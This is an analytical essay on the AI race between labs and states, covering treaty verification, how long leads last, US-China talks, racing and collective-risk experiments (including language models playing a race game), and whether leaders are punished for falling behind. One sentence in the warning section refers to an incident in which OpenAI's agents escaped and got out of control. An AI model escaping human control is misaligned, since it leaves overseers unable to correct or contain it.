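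It would also be hard to deter a rival from breaking an agreement. Hunter Ash, whom the forum post quotes at length, agrees with Tan that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics say, building it is the same as using it. If one country builds a system in secret and manages to control it, the country that kept the agreement finds out too late to retaliate.

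Aschenbrenner expects any treaty to break down for this reason. A government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that being a few months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". A 5 percent chance each year that a rival is secretly breaking the agreement adds up to a 23 percent chance over five years. In the earlier example, where losing was as bad as a disaster and the risk of disaster was 30 percent, a state could tolerate only a 22 percent chance of cheating, so it would have good reason to reject a five-year ban even if its rival were probably honest.

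The forum post answers only part of this. Ash says that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%", but the threshold for a ban is 50 percent only if a disaster is no worse than victory is good. Ash's point about secret projects is stronger, since the post itself says that the hard part is checking whether the other side has stopped. The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out other responses, such as bombing the data centres if a country discovers a secret project before it is finished. This might deter cheating, but it is also how Katzke and Futerman expect a war to start.

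### How long would a lead last?

Coming second would be much less frightening if the loser could soon catch up. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line. The first country to reach the Moon won the space race, but a country that builds the best AI this year has to do it again next year. A lead would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or disable its rival. They think politicians who talk about winning should say whether they mean that.

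Leads in AI have also been short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about how the model worked, but competitors could see from its success that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. So a leader that moves faster also gives its rivals more to copy.

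Some technologies spread much more slowly. Countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and practical skill as well as ideas. AI depends on all three, and companies can copy a method much more easily than the chips they need to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one or two years.

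*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, a short essay, lists what a country could do with a year's lead in AI: hack its rival's AI projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while its rival caught up. The author doubts that anyone in favour of racing has chosen among these options. The lead might be decisive for a country willing to start a war, but otherwise it would bring wealth and influence without lasting safety.

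The main exception is recursive self-improvement, which could make a small lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because progress usually brings diminishing returns and AI would still need chips and electricity. But they wrote in May 2026, before METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That report makes the fear of a permanent lead harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that leads will last, since competitors may get the same help a few months later.

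Astral Codex Ten accepts the idea of a race with China and argues that safety rules would hardly affect it. The testing and reporting that American states have asked for would add perhaps 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. With that added cost, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one 9.8 times as large. A government that wants only precautions like these doesn't have to choose between safety and winning. Pausing alone for a year, however, would use up at least half of a lead of one or two years.

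### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government describes AI as a race it intends to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is competing for global dominance and that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, he thinks the risk of disaster is smaller than the enmity, though he has not given a figure for either.

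By autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments were at least discussing the danger. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders made that agreement at a summit in September. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Astral Codex Ten had earlier written that China's leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence and planned to follow closely behind the United States while putting AI to use in factories and weapons. Agreeing on a word is weak evidence that China's leaders have changed their minds, but if they have, they now have more reason to fear both losing and a disaster.

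Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but they did not announce what these would be.

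The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. The agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, even if both keep to it. The safety channel could do more to slow the race, because states that distrust each other need ways to reassure each other.

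These positions are the reverse of what Roussel and colleagues' model predicts. In the model, the leader is readier to pause and the state behind is readier to gamble, but here the leader rejected common rules and the country behind asked for cooperation. Trump may think that a catastrophe is unlikely or would do little damage. China also gave up nothing when Xi made his appeal, and a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. To learn whether China would accept a limit, the United States would have to offer one that bound both countries and that each could check. Trump may also have political reasons to prefer racing, which the model leaves out because it treats each country as a single decision-maker.

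Washington has meanwhile tried to slow China down. It tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved afterwards. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

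In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But a country that can't buy chips may conclude that its rival means to dominate it, and may then fear losing the race even more. If export controls doubled America's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 points but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster would stay at 75 percent.

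## Do people take more risks when they fall behind or when others share the danger?

Economic models of the AI race include guesses about how racers respond to each other and to danger. Researchers can test some of these guesses by paying people to play simple games. In one recent experiment, people raced for a prize and only the winner was in danger. An older series of experiments put a whole group in danger together, without a race.

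### Racing for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in anonymous pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player got 2.4 tokens and the other got 0.6. If both chose it, they got 2 tokens each, and if both chose safe development, they got 1 each.

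The players didn't know when the race would end. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A player could earn at most about 20 tokens from nine rounds of development, so the prize mattered far more than the payments along the way.

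The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while the loser got no prize but faced no such risk. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The table shows what you could expect to earn, in tokens, if you and your opponent each stuck to one choice for the whole race.

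| You | Your opponent | 10 percent maximum risk | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 percent, unsafe development has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the opponent's choice, so the game is a stag hunt.

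### What the racers did

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. A possible reason is that in both versions, as the table shows, the better choice depends on the opponent. The higher figure at 10 percent is harder to interpret because the researchers added that version months later with a different mix of participants, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

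The researchers had also expected people who like risk to choose unsafe development more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 tokens to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Their choice did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice much better. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time chose it about 70 percent of the time if the opponent had just done so. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Copying would itself make the two members of a pair behave alike, so that analysis may understate the effect.

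The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development to about 57 percent. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. When a player had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead, if anything, made another one more likely. Averaged over all situations, race position made no clear difference. People who opened with an unsafe move were only slightly more likely to make unsafe moves later.

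Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their preregistered predictions failed, and they call the patterns exploratory. Players also got ahead or fell behind through their own earlier choices rather than by assignment, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits of people who fall behind.

### Only the winner was in danger

The experiment's main limitation is that only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback. Unsafe choices brought in more tokens every round, so players who were behind risked little by making them. This could explain why people who were behind took more risks, even if they had no particular fear of losing.

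At 90 percent, losing on purpose can even earn you more tokens on average. If your opponent is unsafe in every round and you play safe once, then unsafe from then on, you finish half a step behind and can expect about 17 tokens. You can expect only 7 if you match your opponent from the start and tie.

In a real catastrophe, the company in second place would be harmed too, so the experiment provides some evidence about how people respond to a rival who takes risks, but very little about how they respond to a danger they share with that rival.

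### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models each play the game against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models.

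GPT-5.4-nano's figure of 54 percent was close to the human one, but it seems to have got there differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5, which was much more cautious than people, the share was 51 percent.

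People also differed far more from one another than copies of the same AI model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two, and in both of those each side began with a safe move.

Some of the AI models responded to the level of risk more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round at 10 percent risk and in 54 percent of rounds at 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5 went from nearly always unsafe to almost never unsafe as the risk rose. This is closer than human play was to the predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which simulated players copy whichever strategies earn more. In its standard form, that model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk.

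Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, by contrast, measured risk tolerance made no difference. If a company let AI agents make decisions like these, its instructions to them could matter about as much as its choice of model.

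Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models' risk-taking. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

It is also unclear how well AI models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, which correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models would probably do better. But we can't infer from a model's play what the head of a company would do, and here too the loser of the race was never in danger.

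### When the whole group loses

In a collective-risk game, everyone in a group loses money unless they together pay enough to prevent the loss. Each person bears the loss in full, as each racer would in a shared catastrophe.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its design. Six people started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left, and the money in the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing everything.

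When the risk of losing the remaining money was 90 percent, paying was worthwhile. Someone who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20, while a member of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4. Even so, only about half the groups reached the target. When the risk was 10 percent, paying nothing was better on average, because a member of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36.

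Later groups have often done better, perhaps because they could communicate. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a similar game in which players announced how much they meant to give, once at the start and again halfway through. A group that missed the target was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target reached it. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, although this did not sway players determined to contribute nothing.

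### When nobody knows how much is enough

Groups are much worse at avoiding a shared loss when they don't know how much they must contribute to prevent it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't mention the climate to the students, so the results may apply to other shared dangers.

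When the target was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the students knew the target but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only about 77 on average. Of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty, 16 had no chance of avoiding the loss, the other four had at most a 20 percent chance, and all 20 suffered it.

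The reason is that one person's chips no longer decide the outcome. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has pledges for exactly 150, anyone who holds back a few expensive chips saves a few euros and loses €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The buyer spends €1 on that chip and gains 20 cents, of which 15 cents come from the lower risk and 5 cents are paid on every chip. The group of ten gains €2, but nine tenths of that goes to the other members. The buyer is in much the same position as a racing lab in Gan's model.

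In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the two economists varied the range to find out how much uncertainty a group can stand. If *X* is each person's loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* what a chip pays each member, a selfish player will do their part only if the range is no wider than

*X* / (*c* − *b*) = 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

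The table compares this prediction with what happened. It shows how much one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer once the group's total is inside the range.

| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30 percent chance |
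| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one had a 7 percent chance |

The fall between the second and third rows is striking because the two ranges are nearly the same. Even so, people were more generous than the theory predicts for purely selfish players, who would have bought no chips once the range was too wide. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups.

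Uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. In the 2012 experiment, groups that knew only that the target was between 100 and 200 chips proposed buying 166 on average, pledged about 158 and then bought 77. In groups that knew the exact target, nearly everyone bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Only two of 200 students fell well short, and each caused their group to miss the target.

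Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so in this respect an AI race looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top. Real companies would therefore find it harder than Fudenberg and Koh's firms to keep to a safe speed. Disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may matter less, as long as everyone agrees it would be much worse than slowing down.

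### Can a warning restore cooperation?

Hurlstone and colleagues tested what happens when uncertainty about the target shrinks partway through the game. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two other sets of groups started with that range, then unexpectedly learned after five rounds that it was narrower.

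| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning made little difference. The precise one led people to pay significantly more, but with only ten groups of each kind, the rise in the share of groups reaching $120 could have been chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which works out to $22 per player.

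Uncertainty reduced contributions less here than in the German experiments. Groups that never learned the target still paid 85 percent as much as groups that knew it, perhaps because they played ten rounds and could see who was paying. That is encouraging for AI, where companies can also watch each other and adjust, at least when they aren't hiding what their models can do.

But an AI accident is unlikely to provide the kind of warning that worked. People learned from the escape of OpenAI's agents that AI systems can get out of control, but they didn't learn even roughly how much safety work would be enough, let alone to within 10 percent. Careful testing of what models can do might narrow that estimate more than an accident would.

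### Putting the two halves together

In both kinds of game, people mostly did what they expected others to do. Racers copied their opponent's last move, and group members kept their pledges when they could see that the others had good reason to keep theirs. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of a race in which restraint depends on trust better than the idea that people will run any risk to avoid losing. People who shared a danger stopped cooperating when each person's effort changed the chance of disaster only slightly, but sharing the danger did not in itself make them reckless.

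We can't simply combine these results, though. In the collective-risk games, money that one player keeps doesn't come from anybody else, and nobody wins a prize for contributing less than the others. Everyone who could be harmed also helps decide what the group does, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no say in the race. Testing whether companies race faster because others share the harm would require changing who bears the loss while keeping the race the same, and none of these experiments does that.

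A direct test could use the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, with a few changes. Suppose each unsafe choice adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident. The experimenters give everyone £10 at the start and assign pairs at random to one of three versions:

- The racer who causes an accident loses £10.
- The racer who causes it loses £1, and nine bystanders lose £1 each.
- Both racers lose £10, whichever of them causes it.

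The accident does £10 of damage in both of the first two versions, but an unsafe choice costs the person who makes it 50p in the first and 5p in the second. Selfish players who stood to gain 20p from an unsafe choice would make it only in the second. If people took no more risks in the second version than in the first, they would be treating strangers' losses much like their own, which would weaken the argument that racers ignore harm to outsiders.

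Comparing the first and third versions would test Tan's claim that the fear of shared ruin cancels out. If your opponent has a 40 percent chance of ruining you both, your own unsafe choice costs you only 30p in expectation, because the added risk matters only if your opponent doesn't cause an accident first. If you were sure your opponent would cause one, your unsafe choice would cost you nothing. People who care about their opponent would instead be more careful in the third version, so the experimenters should also ask players what they expect their opponent to do.

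In each version, half the pairs could compete for the prize as before, and the other half could have it awarded by lottery. This would show whether ignoring other people's losses does far more damage when players compete for a prize, as it does in Gan's model. A coin toss could also give one player in each pair a one-step head start, so being behind would no longer depend on a player's earlier choices.

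An experiment like this would need more people than the original. Detecting a difference as small as the one between the 10 and 60 percent versions would take at least 135 racers in each of the six conditions, or more than 800 in all. Reliably measuring how much the prize adds would take several times as many. Such an experiment is affordable when each participant earns a few pounds.

Even then, the players would be risking their own money, while the head of an AI company or a government acts for other people and can lose the job. Another version could have each racer play on behalf of five others, who share the winnings and can vote to replace the racer after any round. If racers took more risks when they faced a vote, fear of dismissal would be adding to their fear of losing the prize.

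## Are leaders punished for falling behind?

Falling behind in an AI race can hurt a chief executive or president in ways it doesn't hurt the company or country, such as by losing them their job. Suppose a six-month lag would reduce a company's value by 5 percent and get its chief executive fired. The shareholders might accept the lag in exchange for a safer product, but the chief executive, who makes the decision, probably wouldn't. Companies can also recover from a lag, as Google did after 2023, but an executive fired over one rarely gets the job back.

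Leaders are unusually easy to punish for losing to a rival. Testers rank new AI models within days of release, so everyone in the industry soon knows who is ahead. The loser can't easily argue that nobody could have done better, because a competitor did. It is also obvious whom to replace, since a company has one chief executive and a country has one president. Disasters that a careful leader prevented, however, don't appear in any ranking.

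### Leaders who lose wars

War offers the longest record of what happens to leaders who lose to a rival. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) distinguishes three fates after a defeat: a leader may stay in power, lose power, or lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death. In mixed regimes, which are neither democracies nor full dictatorships, leaders were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether they lost narrowly or disastrously. In democracies and full dictatorships, leaders who accepted a modest defeat could usually avoid exile, prison or death.

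Goemans argues that what leaders expect to happen to them after a defeat affects how long wars last. The leader of a mixed regime gains nothing personally by settling for a modest defeat, and so may fight on for a small chance of victory, even if that makes a disastrous defeat more likely. On this account, the chance of losing office doesn't by itself explain why governments kept fighting the First World War for four years, because what leaders expected to happen to them afterwards also mattered.

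In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) studies whether a leader's punishment for losing a war depends on who got the country into it. Croco calls a leader culpable if the war began under that leader, or if the leader took over partway through and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Richard Nixon, who inherited the Vietnam War from a president of the other party, was therefore not culpable. Across the 85 wars and 396 leaders in Croco's work, people at home tended to punish culpable leaders who lost and spare those who were not culpable. In a later book, *Peace at What Price?*, Croco argues that culpability predicts a leader's fate better than the type of government does.

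Culpable leaders were also more likely to end their wars on favourable terms. They may have fought harder because they had more to lose personally. The difference could also arise because leaders tend to start wars they expect to win, while those who take over midway often do so because the war is going badly.

If boards and voters treat AI in the same way, the leader most likely to be punished is one who deliberately slows down and is then overtaken. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in an essay under his own name, so if a rival overtakes the company next spring, it will be easy to blame him. A successor who inherited the lag would be less likely to be blamed.

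### Gambling to keep the job

Political scientists call a losing leader's decision to fight on "gambling for resurrection". The same thing could happen in an AI lab. Suppose the head of a lab that has fallen behind will keep the job only if the lab catches up within a year. Careful development gives the lab a 20 percent chance of catching up. Dropping its safety work raises the chance to 40 percent but might also cause a disaster, after which the head would certainly lose the job.

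Someone who cared only about the job would drop the safety work as long as the chance of disaster was below 50 percent, because half of 40 percent is still 20 percent. The head of a leading lab has less reason to take that risk.

| | Chance of keeping the job if careful | Chance if fast and no disaster occurs | Highest risk of disaster worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a lab that is behind | 20% | 40% | 50% |
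| Head of a leading lab | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| Head of a lab that is behind, with prison after a disaster | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The head of the struggling lab accepts so much danger because a disaster would mostly take away a job they were already likely to lose. In the last row, a disaster also brings prison, which this person considers three times as bad as dismissal, and the tolerable risk falls from 50 percent to 8 percent. A leader's caution therefore depends on how much worse a disaster would be for them than an ordinary defeat. Goemans's mixed regimes kept fighting for the same reason.

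The heads of real labs care about more than their jobs, and a disaster could kill them too, so the 50 percent figure is not a prediction. But evidence from civil wars suggests that leaders do gamble when they are responsible for the war. In civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010, these leaders were less likely to make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome.

The studies of war are good evidence that personal punishment affects leaders' choices, but they probably overstate how strongly it would affect most AI leaders. A defeated government may have to surrender territory after thousands of its citizens have died, while a company that falls behind can release a better model a few months later. Its chief executive can also expect a comfortable retirement, which a deposed ruler can't count on.

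### The missile gap

A leader can be accused of losing a race even when their country is winning it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit with a rocket that could also have carried a nuclear warhead to the United States. Over the next three years John F. Kennedy, then a senator, accused President Eisenhower's government of letting the Soviets get ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap".

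Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, because photographs taken by American spy planes covered large parts of the Soviet Union and showed little sign of a large missile force. But he didn't want to reveal what the photographs showed, and they didn't cover the whole country. Kennedy won the 1960 election against Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, by about 0.2 percent of the popular vote. A few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no missile gap. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had.

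The 1960 election was so close that the missile gap may have lost Nixon the presidency, but so may that year's recession or his poor performance in the first televised debate. The case is therefore better evidence of what politicians feared than of how voters chose. Kennedy couldn't easily drop the issue after he had campaigned on it, and his government planned a force of 1,000 new Minuteman missiles even though it knew by then that the United States was ahead.

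A challenger could just as easily allege an "AI gap." Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent weren't sure. Yet the strongest models are American, and the United States has far more computing power than China. An accusation that a president had let China get ahead would therefore fit what many voters already believed, and a president who knew it was false might have to reveal secret intelligence or a company's unreleased models to disprove it.

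Falling behind in AI is less visible to voters than to people in the industry. The United States could fall behind China without most voters noticing, or voters could blame the president for falling behind when the country hasn't.

### When boards dismiss chief executives

Standard economic theory predicts that a company's board will judge its chief executive against competitors. If the whole industry has a bad year, the board should disregard losses that no chief executive could have prevented and dismiss its own only for doing worse than others. If boards followed this rule, chief executives would face a strong blame asymmetry, because they would have reason to fear losing to a rival but not a disaster that hit every company alike.

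Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, found that boards don't judge chief executives only by how their companies perform relative to peers. They studied 3,365 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009, 875 of them forced. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, its chief executives were twice as likely to be dismissed. A slump in the whole stock market had a similar but smaller effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that a fall in industry performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the probability of dismissal by about 50 percent, even after accounting for the company's own performance.

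Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that boards did make allowances for bad luck in the industry. Jenter and Kanaan used more data and what they consider a better method, so either boards changed or the older studies missed the effect. If the newer result holds for AI, the chief executive of a careful lab could lose their job after an accident at a careless one, which should give every chief executive some personal reason to care about the whole industry's safety.

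Even so, dismissal was fairly rare. The 875 cases came from 3,042 firms over 17 years. That would be about 1.7 percent a year if every firm had been in the data throughout, but many weren't, so the true rate must be somewhat higher. Even when a risk of a few percent doubles, most chief executives keep their jobs. The study also measured ordinary slumps, after which the company and its board still existed.

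### Why managers prefer to fail in company

Boards may blame managers for shared failures but blame them more for failing alone. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to explain why a manager might copy a competitor's decision despite having evidence against it.

In the model, some managers are good and others are bad, but nobody knows which, not even the managers. Good managers all see the same evidence, which is usually right but sometimes misleads them all. Bad managers see only noise. A manager's career depends on whether investors think the manager is good, which they judge by the outcome of the manager's decision and by what the other manager did.

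Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of managers are good and their evidence is right 80 percent of the time. The table shows investors' estimate of the chance that the second manager to decide is good, if they assume that each manager acts on his or her own evidence.

| | Made the same choice as the first manager | Made a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| The choice was right | 65% | 53% |
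| The choice was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong along with a competitor hardly suffers, because investors started out giving the manager a 50 percent chance of being good, and good managers are sometimes wrong together. But if only one of the two is wrong, that manager looks incompetent. Two good managers would have made the same choice, so at least one of these two must be bad, and investors will suspect the one who was wrong.

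Now suppose the first manager runs an AI lab and has decided to race, while the second has evidence that racing is a mistake. Because their evidence conflicts, the second manager thinks either choice is equally likely to be right. Investors' estimate will average 33 percent if the second manager slows down and 56 percent if the second manager races. The second manager therefore races, and would slow down only if about 88 percent sure that it was right. If investors realise that managers are copying one another, they learn nothing from the copying and their estimate stays at 50 percent, which is still better for the second manager than 33.

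Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the effect as "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other even if good managers don't all see the same evidence. The first manager's decision to race is a sign that racing is right, so a second manager who wants to look right will often follow even if there is no blame to share. This can happen even if racing looked only slightly better than slowing down to begin with.

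The model applies equally to slowing down, however. If the first lab slows down, the head of the second can do the same without looking foolish. This may partly explain why the heads of rival labs agreed so quickly with Amodei's call for a slower race, though they also gave up very little by agreeing. On this view, Anthropic's delay could help even if it barely changes the danger, because the next chief executive to delay an AI model would stand out less.

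### Who has lost a job over AI?

The most prominent case is Demis Hassabis, who gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, Nolan (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that several prominent researchers had left for Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab's daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but did not receive Hassabis's title.

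Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) gives further reasons to think that Google wanted a change. Some people who had worked with Hassabis said he often put science ahead of making money, and a source said that senior leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed his replacement. Hassabis said he was changing roles because artificial general intelligence was close, and Pichai told staff that they had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on it. Alphabet did not explain what prompted the move.

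Hassabis became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and staff disagreed about whether this was a promotion or a demotion. If it was a punishment, it was a mild one. Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent after the news, so investors don't seem to have wanted him to go, but the fall may also have been a reaction to the departures of Jeff Dean and other famous researchers, announced the same day. The missed deadlines probably contributed to the change, since a lab that was clearly ahead would have had less reason to reorganise.

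Other cases are no clearer. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left under pressure from the board in December 2024. Nvidia had by then taken most of the market for AI chips, but Intel was also losing billions of dollars on its factories. A year later, after long delays to an improved version of Siri, Apple announced that its head of AI, John Giannandrea, would retire, but it did not call this a dismissal.

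Pichai has kept his job, although Nolan points out that Google was trying to catch up for the second time in four years. The first time, after ChatGPT took Google by surprise, he merged its two AI labs and in 2023 gave Hassabis the bigger job of running them. Hassabis may have lost that job in 2026 because Google fell behind again. Governments at war also replace people below the leader, and those that replace their foreign minister tend to end a losing war sooner, perhaps because the leader can then accept defeat without taking all the blame.

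Founders are even harder to remove. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, stayed in charge after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in 2025, and hired a new head of AI. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the votes on most matters. OpenAI was in the lead when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the best-known dismissal at an AI company. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within five days.

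Research on ordinary companies is therefore a poor guide to what the head of an AI company has to fear, because it mostly covers chief executives whom a board could easily replace. It may apply much better to the people one level down, who run the teams that build the models and have a large say in how long to test them. The people replaced in the Google, Apple and Meta cases were at that level.

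### Would voters punish a slower country?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, including 54 percent of Republicans. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

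Voters also rank caution above winning when pollsters ask about both. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In the Pew Research Center survey, 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats.

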